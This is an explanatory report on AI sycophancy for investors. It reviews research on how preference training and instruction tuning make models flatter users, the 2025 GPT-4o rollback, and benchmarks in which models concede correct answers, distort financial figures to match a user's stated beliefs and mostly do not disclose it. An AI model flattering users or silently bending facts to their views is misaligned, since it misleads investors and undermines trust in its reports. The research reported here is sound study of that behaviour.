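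Preference training starts with a person who reads a request and two answers and picks the better one. The developer collects many thousands of these choices and uses them to fit a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a score. The usual formula links the scores to the choices:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))

Here *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the scores of the two answers, and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) turns the difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well.

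Suppose raters compare two replies to Anna, a candid one with a quality of 1.0 and a flattering one with a quality of 0.6. If raters judged quality alone, the flattering reply would win about 40% of comparisons. But if they also enjoy agreement, and this adds 0.8 to the flattering reply, it scores 1.4 and wins about 60%. A rater who spends a minute on the two replies never finds out what happened to the price of steel. The reward model learns only from the raters' choices, so it counts their enjoyment of agreement as quality.

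Training can widen a 60% majority. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of the process, in which the trained model's probability of giving an answer is its old probability multiplied by e^(β*r*), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Here *r* is the answer's score, and β measures how hard the developer pushes for a high score.

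If the model started out giving Anna each reply half the time, the flattering share would rise to 60% with β at 1 and to 88% with β at 5. If it started out flattering her only 1% of the time, the share would reach 7% with β at 5. Shapira and colleagues conclude more generally that a model can shift only a little toward flattery if it is already very likely to give the right answer, whatever the user thinks.

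Their mechanism depends on raters favouring agreement, and there was early evidence that they do. Sharma and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed a public collection of comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful of two answers. The researchers described each pair by 23 features and fitted a statistical model that predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs not used to fit it. Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs.

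### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The company had given users' approval more weight, with effects it did not intend. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

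OpenAI had started using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT as an additional reward. It said this may have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement on the episode, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback. Users press the buttons seconds after reading an answer, so Anna would have rated the advice on steel when it pleased her most.

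OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. User trials went well, as one would expect if users liked the flattery, although some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI admitted, in a statement quoted by Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, that its pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. The episode is strong evidence that preference signals can make a widely used product flatter people more, though it is old evidence about how today's products behave.

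### How much of it comes from human raters

Yang and colleagues question whether preference training is usually the main cause. They took three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training and ran the three tests on every copy. The table gives the average across the models.

| Test | After pre-training | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
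|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval: gives up a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Perez: matches the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| ELEPHANT: flatters in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

In personal advice, the models scored 47% after pre-training, and nearly all the later rise came during instruction tuning, before preference training began. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues also found that the datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy were all used for instruction tuning. They conclude that developers' choice of training examples may matter more than users' preference for agreement.

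Although the averages don't show it, two of the three models became noticeably more likely to match the user's opinion after instruction tuning, by 8.7 and 13.9 points. For the model with the larger rise, most of the increase came after preference training, in a further stage that rewards answers a program can check. That increase is hard to explain by human raters preferring flattery, which suggests that the behaviour has more than one cause. All three models are far smaller than the ones most investors use.

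Bhattacharjee and colleagues re-examined raters' choices, including the kind of data that Sharma and colleagues had used. In that collection, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, and only 1.5 points in a collection from five countries designed to capture varied values. Much of the preference for agreement appeared when the user was right.

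When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the raters from five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So raters' preference for flattery depends on who they are and what they think their task is. If a company asked raters of investment advice to reward warnings that later proved useful, it might get a very different reward model than if it asked them which answer they liked.

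Many developers now have an AI model do some of the rating, but this doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request didn't mention flattery, but the instructions for social harmony were to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

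They then trained a small model against 20 such values. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite of each value. The effect is small, and they had picked values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values moved the rate in both directions. Still, a broker that tells its AI grader to reward "supportive" answers could unintentionally train an assistant to flatter.

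### How often recent models do it

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also give the widest recent comparison. They sent 3,298 messages to 14 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama. They wrote each message to push the model to agree with a doubtful claim, using tactics such as emotional pressure, flattery of the model or an appeal to authority. When the models had no other information about the user, the best one agreed inappropriately 0.18% of the time and the worst 47.88%.

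These rates do not measure how often AI models flatter people in ordinary conversations, because ordinary users are not trying to elicit flattery. They do show that, under the same pressure, one product could almost never flatter investors while another does so half the time. Mamuta's listeners could have been using either, so the claim that "AI flatters investors" may be much more accurate for some of them than for others.

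The models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement (34.2% of messages) than with users who seemed open to it (14.0%). Anna would probably do better to ask what could go wrong with her plan than to say she has made up her mind.

AI models have been prone to flattery when giving personal advice. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 42% of cases in an evaluation behind ELEPHANT, models approved of behaviour that readers of an online forum had condemned. A question about investing one's savings is similar in some ways to those forum posts, because the writer has a stake in the answer, has usually told only one side, and hopes to hear that the decision was right.

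### Tests on financial questions

The closest test of Mamuta's claim comes from Writer, an American company that sells AI systems to businesses. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions with correct answers about companies' financial reports. In some trials the user rejected the model's answer, sometimes proposing a wrong one instead. In others the researchers gave the model invented details about the user's beliefs, preferences and past behaviour that pointed away from the correct answer.

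The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the models on FinanceBench, the simpler of two sets of questions. For disputes, it gives the lower of each model's two scores. The last column gives scores after another AI model tried to remove the biasing details.

| Model | No pressure | User disputes the answer | Details about the user conflict with the answer | Same details, after filtering |
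|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 87% | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 69% | 55% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 24% | 61% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 79% | 66% | 32% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 79% | 74% | 27% | 60% |

Disputing a model's answer usually lowered its accuracy modestly, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 87% to 45% in one version. Adding details about the user lowered accuracy much more. Gemini 3 Pro lost 59 points this way, though no one had disputed its answer. Extra text alone cannot explain the drop, because accuracy hardly changed when Zhao and colleagues added neutral material instead.

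When the models followed a client's preferences, they mostly did not say so. GPT-5.2 failed to mention the influence in 76% of its wrong answers on these questions, and Gemini 3 Pro in 52%. One could defend following a client's preferences if the model disclosed it, but an investor who receives a wrong figure without that disclosure has no reason to suspect that her own opinions produced it.

The harder questions required the models to find the reports themselves with software tools, which is closer to how an AI agent works. Kimi K2 Thinking's accuracy fell from 50% to 12% when the request included details about the user. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 65% in that test, but its accuracy fell to 54% when the same kind of details came from a memory tool, and none of its wrong answers in the memory test acknowledged those details. The memory test resembles the situation of a client who connects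 an agent with a long memory to her brokerage account.

The study has an important limit as a test of the warning, because Zhao and colleagues measured whether models got facts about companies right, not whether they approved of foolish plans. They also wrote user details that conflicted with each correct answer, which a real client's history would rarely do so neatly. Even so, a model does a client more harm by misreporting a company's debt to suit her optimism than by calling her clever.

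*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) reports, however, that models resist pressure from motivated investors better than people do. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' findings. Human advisers also flatter clients, and a model may defer to a client's beliefs but do so less than a person would.

None of the models that Zhao, Bhattacharjee or Jain and their colleagues tested was Russian, so their figures don't show how often YandexGPT or Sber's GigaChat flatters a client. The best and worst foreign models differed too much to make guessing wise. The results are relevant to Russian investors who connect ChatGPT or Claude to an account at BCS, because those programs run on models from the same families as those tested.

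### Whether flattery grows with time

Mamuta said that an agent adapts to the investor and starts to flatter them over time. During that time, the conversation gets longer, the user reveals more opinions, and the program may store a profile of the user for later conversations. Researchers have been able to separate the effects of these changes.

Length alone does not seem to be the cause. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a 32,000-token exchange (more than 20,000 English words) about science, mathematics and coding before the test message, inappropriate agreement fell by 1.45 points. A personal conversation of the same length raised inappropriate agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when the conversation was with a different user.

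A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the message, had the largest effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. All 14 models showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the person and the claim. When the long technical exchange came between the profile and the message, inappropriate agreement rose by only 2.42 points.

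Those users were invented. Jain and colleagues instead asked 38 American students to use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, and each sent 90 requests on average. The researchers then had five models answer requests for personal advice, with and without access to what the chatbot had learned about a student, and used another model to judge whether the answers were too agreeable.

A stored profile raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to GPT-5.1. The profile did not matter for Llama 4 Scout, but its agreement rose by 25% with a student's real conversation and by 15% even with an artificial one.

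Jain and colleagues also looked at whether explanations of politics drifted towards the student's own views, and found that they did so only when the model could infer those views. An investor's opinions are usually much easier to infer, because her portfolio reveals them. For example, an agent that can read Anna's account would quickly learn that she likes steel.

*OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, similarly found that models used more deferential and agreeing language with memory switched on, for users with very different backgrounds. But the instructions for the memory trials also told the model to act as the user's friend, which may explain some of the change. OpenAI also said in its account of the GPT-4o episode that memory can amplify sycophancy.

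The evidence supports a modified version of Mamuta's claim. Flattery tends to increase as a program gets more information about the user. This often takes time, but a user who pastes in a page about herself can get the full effect in the first minute. Someone who asks only technical questions for a month may see no effect. All these experiments compare answers with and without personal information but do not follow the same investors for months, so they cannot show whether the effect keeps growing, levels off or fades.

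### What developers do about it

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them control more of ChatGPT's behaviour. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a user's immediate rating of an answer, but it can still mislead when the answer is investment advice, because returns depend partly on luck. If steel shares happen to rise for a year, an investor may be happy with bad advice to buy them, or angry about good advice to stay out.

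Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief. In the example of Anna's two replies, a penalty of 0.4 would lower the flattering reply's reward to 1.0, the same as the candid one's, so training would no longer favour it. Anna would still receive the flattering reply as often as before preference training, because the method uses the smallest correction that stops flattery from increasing. Someone must also decide which beliefs are false. That is easy for a misstated dividend but impossible for a forecast of steel prices, although a developer could treat "this share cannot fall" as false in every case.

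Other remedies start earlier. Yang and colleagues want developers to select training data more carefully from the start, because correcting only preference training would come too late for much of the behaviour they measured. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest rebalancing the raters' choices so that models do not learn from them to agree with users who are wrong. They did not train a model on rebalanced choices, so the benefit is unproven.

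Filtering the information that reaches a model recovered more than half of Gemini 3 Pro's lost accuracy and a little under half of GPT-5.2's, as the table of financial results shows. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, training a model on examples with misleading details about users did not make it reliable.

Filtering out everything personal would create another problem, because an assistant cannot check whether advice suits a client without information about her. The fact that Anna wants the money in March for a flat is much more useful for that check than her opinion that steel is a sure thing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest summarising profiles differently, or leaving them out when a task calls for correction. For investments, that could mean storing a client's deadlines, income and debts, but not her market views.

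OpenAI listed reduced sycophancy among the main advances of GPT-5. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, its published account of the model's testing, that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. The independent results for GPT-5.1 and the low scores of some Claude models in Meta's comparison make these claims believable for at least some products. Those results do not show how much of the improvement came from anti-flattery training and how much from the models being more capable.

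Alongside the improvement in Sonnet 5, Anthropic found slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. These can also hurt investors, but a developer who measured only flattery would count them as successes. If Anna proposed putting money she would not need for 20 years into a cheap, diversified fund, an assistant that listed every possible crash might frighten her into leaving it all in cash.

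Newer models have not improved on every related measure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the company's best result so far on its automated behaviour audit, but the audit covers thousands of simulated situations and much besides flattery. In the same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more likely than its recent predecessors to contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The increase came mainly from cases where the system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever runs the service, steered the model towards a false statement. In its reasoning, the model identified the statement as false but treated going along with it as causing little harm.

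The examples were conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, and a model might well respond more carefully to questions about a client's savings. But a broker that builds an assistant on another company's model writes the system prompt. An instruction there to keep clients confident and encouraged could undo some of the developer's work, and clients would normally never see that instruction.

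## Does flattery weaken an investor's judgement?

Several experiments show that flattering models make people more certain. The evidence that they make people check less, the effect closest to Mamuta's claim, is much more limited. Results conflict on whether people then make worse decisions. In the largest experiment, an ordinary, mildly flattering chatbot improved people's decisions, and a more flattering version had less effect.

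An investor's confidence, research and returns do not always change together. If an assistant praises Anna's plan to buy steel shares, she may feel surer and still read the company's accounts before she buys. She may skip the accounts and make money by luck, or check everything and lose money because the price of steel fell. A researcher who measures only her confidence cannot tell whether the praise harmed her, because confidence is a problem only when it exceeds what the evidence supports.

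### Flattery and confidence

The best-known experiments are about personal conflicts rather than money. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three of them, with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or did not.

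People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point, or 25%, more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others did. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments where participants only imagined being in the quarrel.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the study compared the flattering version with a critical one. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they instructed the critical version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The one-point gap could come from flattery raising people's opinion of themselves, criticism lowering it, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version. They found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so users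 might also mistake an assistant's silence about a plan for consent.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) has a better comparison. It reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version that affirmed their views, one that questioned those views, or one without special instructions. The rest talked about cats and dogs.

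The affirming chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones did the opposite. People who talked to an affirming chatbot also rated themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence. Of the experiments, this one comes closest to the case of Mamuta's investor, who takes praise as proof of being clever.

However, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) summarises the work and reports that the chatbots without special instructions had no effect on political attitudes. That limits what the results imply for investors, most of whom use products that nobody has instructed to flatter them.

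The last of Rathje and colleagues' experiments tested one-sided facts and validation separately. The facts accounted for most of the rise in certainty, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. An investor who watches for compliments may therefore overlook one-sided facts. Three true reasons why steel could keep rising may affect Anna more than being told "You've thought it all out brilliantly".

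### Why true facts can mislead a careful person

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) explain that one-sided facts are so effective because the user treats them as a fair sample, when the assistant has chosen them to fit her idea. She can make this mistake without being vain or lazy.

Suppose Anna thinks her steelmaker is equally likely to be sound or in trouble. Favourable items make up 80% of the news about a sound company and 40% of the news about a company in trouble. Each favourable item should therefore double her odds that the steelmaker is sound. Each unfavourable item should divide them by three, because such items make up 20% of the news about a sound company and 60% of the news about one in trouble.

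The company is in fact in trouble, and of the ten latest items about it, four are favourable and six are not. If Anna sees all ten, her odds become

2⁴ × (1/3)⁶ ≈ 0.02

which means a probability of about 2% that the company is sound. If the assistant shows her only the four favourable items, her odds become 2⁴, or 16 to 1, and the probability rises to 94%. Every item was true and she did the arithmetic correctly. Her mistake was about how the assistant had picked the items. Had she known that it would find four pieces of good news about any company, she would have ignored them and stayed at 50%.

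Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result about users who each bring a model the idea that seems plausible to them and receive examples generated from that idea. On average, the exchange leaves the probability of each possible idea unchanged, so users as a group learn nothing. But each user who keeps receiving such examples becomes surer of her own idea.

The researchers tested this by telling 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asking them to find it. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people first guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the sequences.

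| Sequences the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Ordinary chatbot, no instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot had been told to confirm their guesses. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but they at least learned that their first idea was wrong. In another group, the chatbot praised people's thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% found the rule. That is no worse than with the ordinary chatbot, which again suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the compliments.

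The puzzle took about five minutes, and participants had nothing at stake. Of those who saw random sequences, 16% left before giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those who saw only confirming ones, which may distort the confidence figures somewhat. Participants also depended on the chatbot for every example, whereas an investor can find facts elsewhere.

The effect could grow if the user keeps returning with bolder ideas. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model of this, with the example of a user who suspects a secret pattern in stock-market data. The AI approves, the user proposes a stronger version, and the AI approves that too. In the model, even a perfectly rational user can end up badly wrong. This shows that the spiral is possible, but a model like this can't measure how many investors go through it.

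### Trust and checking

A researcher could test whether flattery stops people thinking critically by comparing how often people look up a figure, open a company's accounts or ask a question that might reveal a serious flaw in their own plan, with and without flattery. None of the experiments above did this. Most measured certainty or trust, and a person can trust an assistant and still check its work.

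In the experiment on real quarrels, Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the flattering version's competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many described it as objective or fair. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but its flattery affected them just as much. Investors who are sceptical of chatbots may therefore be less protected from flattery than they think.

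People's trust in financial advice also depends on how it sounds. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), an experiment with 285 American adults and eight financial decisions, reports that participants judged the same underlying recommendation differently when it came in the style of an AI, an expert or an online community. Style affected their ratings of the message and its safety more than the label naming the source did, and they preferred the expert style even without a label. A chatbot can easily imitate that style. However, the experiment measured ratings and intentions, and participants did not have to act on the advice.

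An Ontario Securities Commission experiment published in 2024 found that Canadians followed an investment suggestion about as closely when it came from an AI as from a human adviser. The experiment predates the agents that brokers now connect to accounts, and it varied the source of the advice rather than its tone.

Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues' *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025) is the research most often quoted on this subject, but it does not cover flattery. It surveyed 319 people who used AI in office and professional work and collected 936 examples from them. Respondents reported less critical thinking on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI, and more where they had more confidence in their own ability.

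Flattery raises trust in the AI, which may lead people to check its answers less. But it also raises their confidence in themselves, which went with more critical thinking in the survey. The survey doesn't show which effect is larger, and it relied on people's own accounts of how hard they had thought. It also doesn't show whether people check less because they trust the AI or trust it more on easy tasks that need little checking.

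### Liking an adviser and choosing well

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) is a small study, but it is the finance study closest to Mamuta's warning. Its 64 participants, recruited at a university, each played an investor with a written profile, such as someone who wants steady dividends. An AI adviser interviewed them about their preferences and then discussed four companies with them. Each participant ranked the companies, and the researchers measured how closely that ranking correlated with one based on a financial expert's scores. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

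In one part of the study, 31 people tried two advisers, one extroverted and agreeable, the other reserved and conscientious. Rankings made with the extroverted adviser correlated at 0.12 with the expert's, compared with 0.26 for the conscientious one. But participants were keener to use the extroverted adviser again, scoring it 5.5 out of 7, against 4.9 for the conscientious one. Where both advisers had understood the client's preferences, people also felt more comfortable relying on the extroverted one.

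The extroverted adviser used more positive words. Takayanagi and colleagues read the conversations and found that this adviser dwelt on an investment's good points and overlooked serious drawbacks. Participants described it as clear and cheerful, and the other adviser as analytical but less confident. Mentioning doubts will often make an adviser sound less confident.

The difference in what people liked is better established than the difference in how well they chose. The researchers don't report testing whether the gap between 0.12 and 0.26 was due to chance, and with 31 people ranking four companies, it easily could be. They used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is far weaker than the programs investors now connect to their accounts. The adviser was also more cheerful than sycophantic, because it was enthusiastic about the companies rather than the participant's own plan.

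Another part of the study more firmly supports the idea that investors cannot tell good AI advice from bad. It compared an adviser that used what it had learned about the client with one that did not. When the interview had captured most of the client's preferences, the correlation was 0.48, significantly better than the other adviser's 0.11. When the interview had failed, the correlation was −0.23, meaning people tended to prefer the less suitable companies. Yet they gave the two advisers similar scores on nearly every question, including trust. A broker that judges its assistant by customer satisfaction could therefore miss such a failure.

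### Whether decisions get worse

Conlon and Schwardmann measured decisions directly, and their main result counts against Mamuta's warning. In March 2026 they had about 1,500 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of 30. The decisions included dividing money between a savings account and a share fund, forecasting the stock market and estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after a chat of about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

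The chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised, on average, supported the way the user was already leaning. If users had simply absorbed these, those leaning in opposite directions would have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% expected this to happen, so Mamuta's intuition is common.

Without a chat, the two groups' final choices differed by about one standard deviation, a measure of how widely choices vary. A chat reduced that gap by about a fifth. Moving away from a first idea isn't always an improvement, but on tasks with a correct answer, people's errors also shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. The researchers found no significant difference between financial decisions and others.

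A one-sided adviser can help if it mentions something the user had missed. Anna wants to buy steel because of reasons she already knows. If an assistant gives her six reasons to buy and four reasons not to, she may learn mostly from the four. This also explains how Batista and Griffiths could get such a different result. Their ordinary chatbot tended to supply examples that fitted the user's guess, and those examples could do little to correct it.

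Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a version told to help people feel confident in their leaning. This raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%, and the chat then made almost no difference to the gap. People became even more certain than after an ordinary chat, but their errors fell by less, although that difference was not significant in every analysis. Extra flattery therefore made people more confident and probably less accurate than an ordinary chat did, as Mamuta would predict. He would not predict, however, that even this version pushed people no further towards their first leaning than deciding alone did.

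The experiment is less reassuring about plans that people care about. Participants had met each problem a few minutes earlier and could win or lose a few dollars. Anna, by contrast, has followed her steelmaker for a year and has told her family about it. Conlon and Schwardmann say that flattery could have stronger effects where a person's identity or pride is involved. Their chatbot also had no stored profile of the user, and such profiles increased flattery in most of the models that Jain, Bhattacharjee and their colleagues tested.

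Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how far pension savers follow AI advice when nobody is flattering them. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, they asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each employee then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio that AI models had produced in 2024, and could revise their choice.

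About 81% of people changed their portfolios, nearly all of them towards the recommendation, but they moved only about half the way. Overall, the gap between the two groups' final portfolios was 37% as large as the gap between their recommendations. If one recommendation had put 70% of the money into risky products and the other 20%, the two groups would have ended up roughly 18 percentage points apart. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

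These savers only partly followed the advice and kept much of their own plan. That protects people against a bad recommendation from outside, but not against flattery of their own plan. The advice in the trial also changed how much risk people took, with those who happened to see the aggressive portfolio taking more, but it did not detectably improve their return for a given amount of risk.

Automated advice has done better in some real accounts. Choi and colleagues cite work by Alberto Rossi and Stephen Utkus (2024) on robo-advisers, programs that build and manage a portfolio for the client. Clients' portfolios became better diversified and earned more for the risk taken, and clients who had been poorly diversified gained more. This may be partly because such a service gives a client like Anna few chances to argue for steel.

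People can make better decisions with AI and still be overconfident. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes research in which people who used AI on a task did better than people who worked without it but overestimated their own scores. In a second study, with 452 participants, people still overestimated their scores when offered a bonus for an accurate estimate. Barber and Odean attributed excess trading to overconfidence, so an assistant might improve each of Anna's choices and still leave her poorer by encouraging her to trade more often.

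### Lasting loss of skill

Mamuta's phrase about losing critical thinking suggests a lasting effect. The study most often cited for this is Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues' *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). They recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays over three sessions with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and many could not accurately quote from an essay they had just written.

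Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it. Only that session tests whether an effect outlasts the use of AI, and that is too few people for a firm conclusion. Milan Stankovic and colleagues later published a comment in which they questioned the sample size and the analysis of the brain recordings, and argued for a more cautious reading. Lower brain activity is also to be expected when a tool does some of the work, and does not by itself show that people have become less able to do that work without it.

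Research on longer use of flattering models has begun, but most of it is about relationships. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a flattering AI with a neutral one, which Cheng and colleagues did not do. Two of its studies also include a challenging AI. Its main result is about how people experience other people after using a flattering AI. That would matter to an investor who stops asking a sceptical spouse for an opinion, but it does not measure the quality of anyone's decisions.

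Surveys cannot supply the missing evidence, because people who misjudge their own scores on a task they have just finished are unlikely to notice a slow decline in skill. A convincing study would randomly assign investors a flattering or a candid assistant for some months, then take it away and have them evaluate unfamiliar investments alone. Mamuta's claim would have direct support if those who had used the flattering assistant missed more problems than the others, and more than they had at the start.

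### What an investor can do about it

Telling people they are talking to an AI does not seem to help, as the experiment with labels showed. General awareness of flattery may not help either. Conlon and Schwardmann found that chats affected people similarly whether or not they named flattery as a major drawback of AI.

Designing chatbots to disagree with users works better. Rathje and colleagues found that chatbots that questioned people made them less certain, but people saw those chatbots as highly biased and preferred the flattering ones. If a broker offered clients both kinds, few might choose the one that questioned them.

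Some evidence suggests that customers do not want unlimited flattery. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more flattering version slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer a flattering model, but they compared it with one that condemned the user, so the two findings are compatible. People may like moderate agreement, in which case a developer could remove the excess without losing many customers.

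The number puzzle results suggest that a fair sample of evidence may be more useful than a list of objections. People who saw random examples found the rule about twice as often as those who saw examples chosen to contradict them. Anna could ask for the company's last ten announcements in order, or ask how shares that had risen as much in a year performed the year after. Neither request reveals what she hopes to hear, and both make it harder for the assistant to leave out bad news.

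Asking a model to correct its own biases is less reliable. *Biased echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, 2025) found that the portfolios ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini suggested were too concentrated and too expensive. Several instructions to correct these biases only partly solved the problem. The study used older models and examined their advice rather than what investors did with it.

A pause can also reduce overreliance, or following advice more than its accuracy warrants. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using a simulated AI that advised people on how to cut carbohydrates from meals. Some participants had to wait for the advice, ask for it, or make their own choice before seeing it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice and an explanation straight away. Participants tended to dislike the designs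 that helped them most.

If Anna decides first and tells a flattering assistant her decision, she gives it an opinion to agree with. She would do better to write down her plan and the facts that would change her mind, and keep the note to herself while she asks about the company. A broker could similarly ask clients for the main reason against a large order before an agent may place it. It could test whether the question changes what clients buy by asking only a random half of them.

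## Does asking several agents protect an investor?

Asking a second agent protects an investor from flattery only if that agent is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistake and the investor will accept an answer they dislike. Most investors already consult several agents and choose the option that suits them best, according to Mamuta's remarks in Kommersant.

### A check or a search for approval

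Suppose three advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. An investor who follows the majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. If the advisers always err together, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single adviser.

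The gain is small even when the mistakes are unrelated. Full agreement is more informative. Three such advisers all give the same answer 28% of the time, and when they do, they are right 77% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree, and their agreement doesn't make the answer more likely to be right.

Now suppose Anna has a bad plan, and each adviser wrongly endorses it with probability 0.4, again independently. All three reject it with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so if she is looking for approval, she will get it from at least one adviser 78.4% of the time.

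The table compares this with stricter ways of using the same three answers. It also shows what happens to a good plan, assuming each adviser endorses it with probability 0.8.

| Anna goes ahead if | Bad plan goes ahead | Good plan goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| the only adviser she asks approves | 40% | 80% |
| at least one of three approves | 78.4% | 99.2% |
| at least two of three approve | 35.2% | 89.6% |
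| all three approve | 6.4% | 51.2% |

An investor who waits for all three agents to approve avoids nearly every bad plan but also gives up about half of the good ones. That is reasonable when she is about to put all her savings into one steelmaker, but too cautious for a small monthly purchase of a bond fund.

Mamuta's phrase about the option that suits investors best could mean either the plan that fits their circumstances or the answer they hoped for. Comparing agents helps Anna if she picks the plan that fits the date she needs her money and the loss she can bear. In that case, one assistant that asks about the flat helps her more than two that praise her research. If she picks the answer she hoped for, each extra agent makes a bad purchase more likely.

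Anna may not even need a second program, because she could sometimes turn a no into a yes by asking the same one twice. *Flippin’ heck* (Klement, 2026) describes research in which Gemini 3.1 Flash recommended buying, holding or selling shares in large American companies. When it reread the same text, its recommendation changed in about 11% of cases for sections of company reports and about 9% for transcripts of calls about company results.

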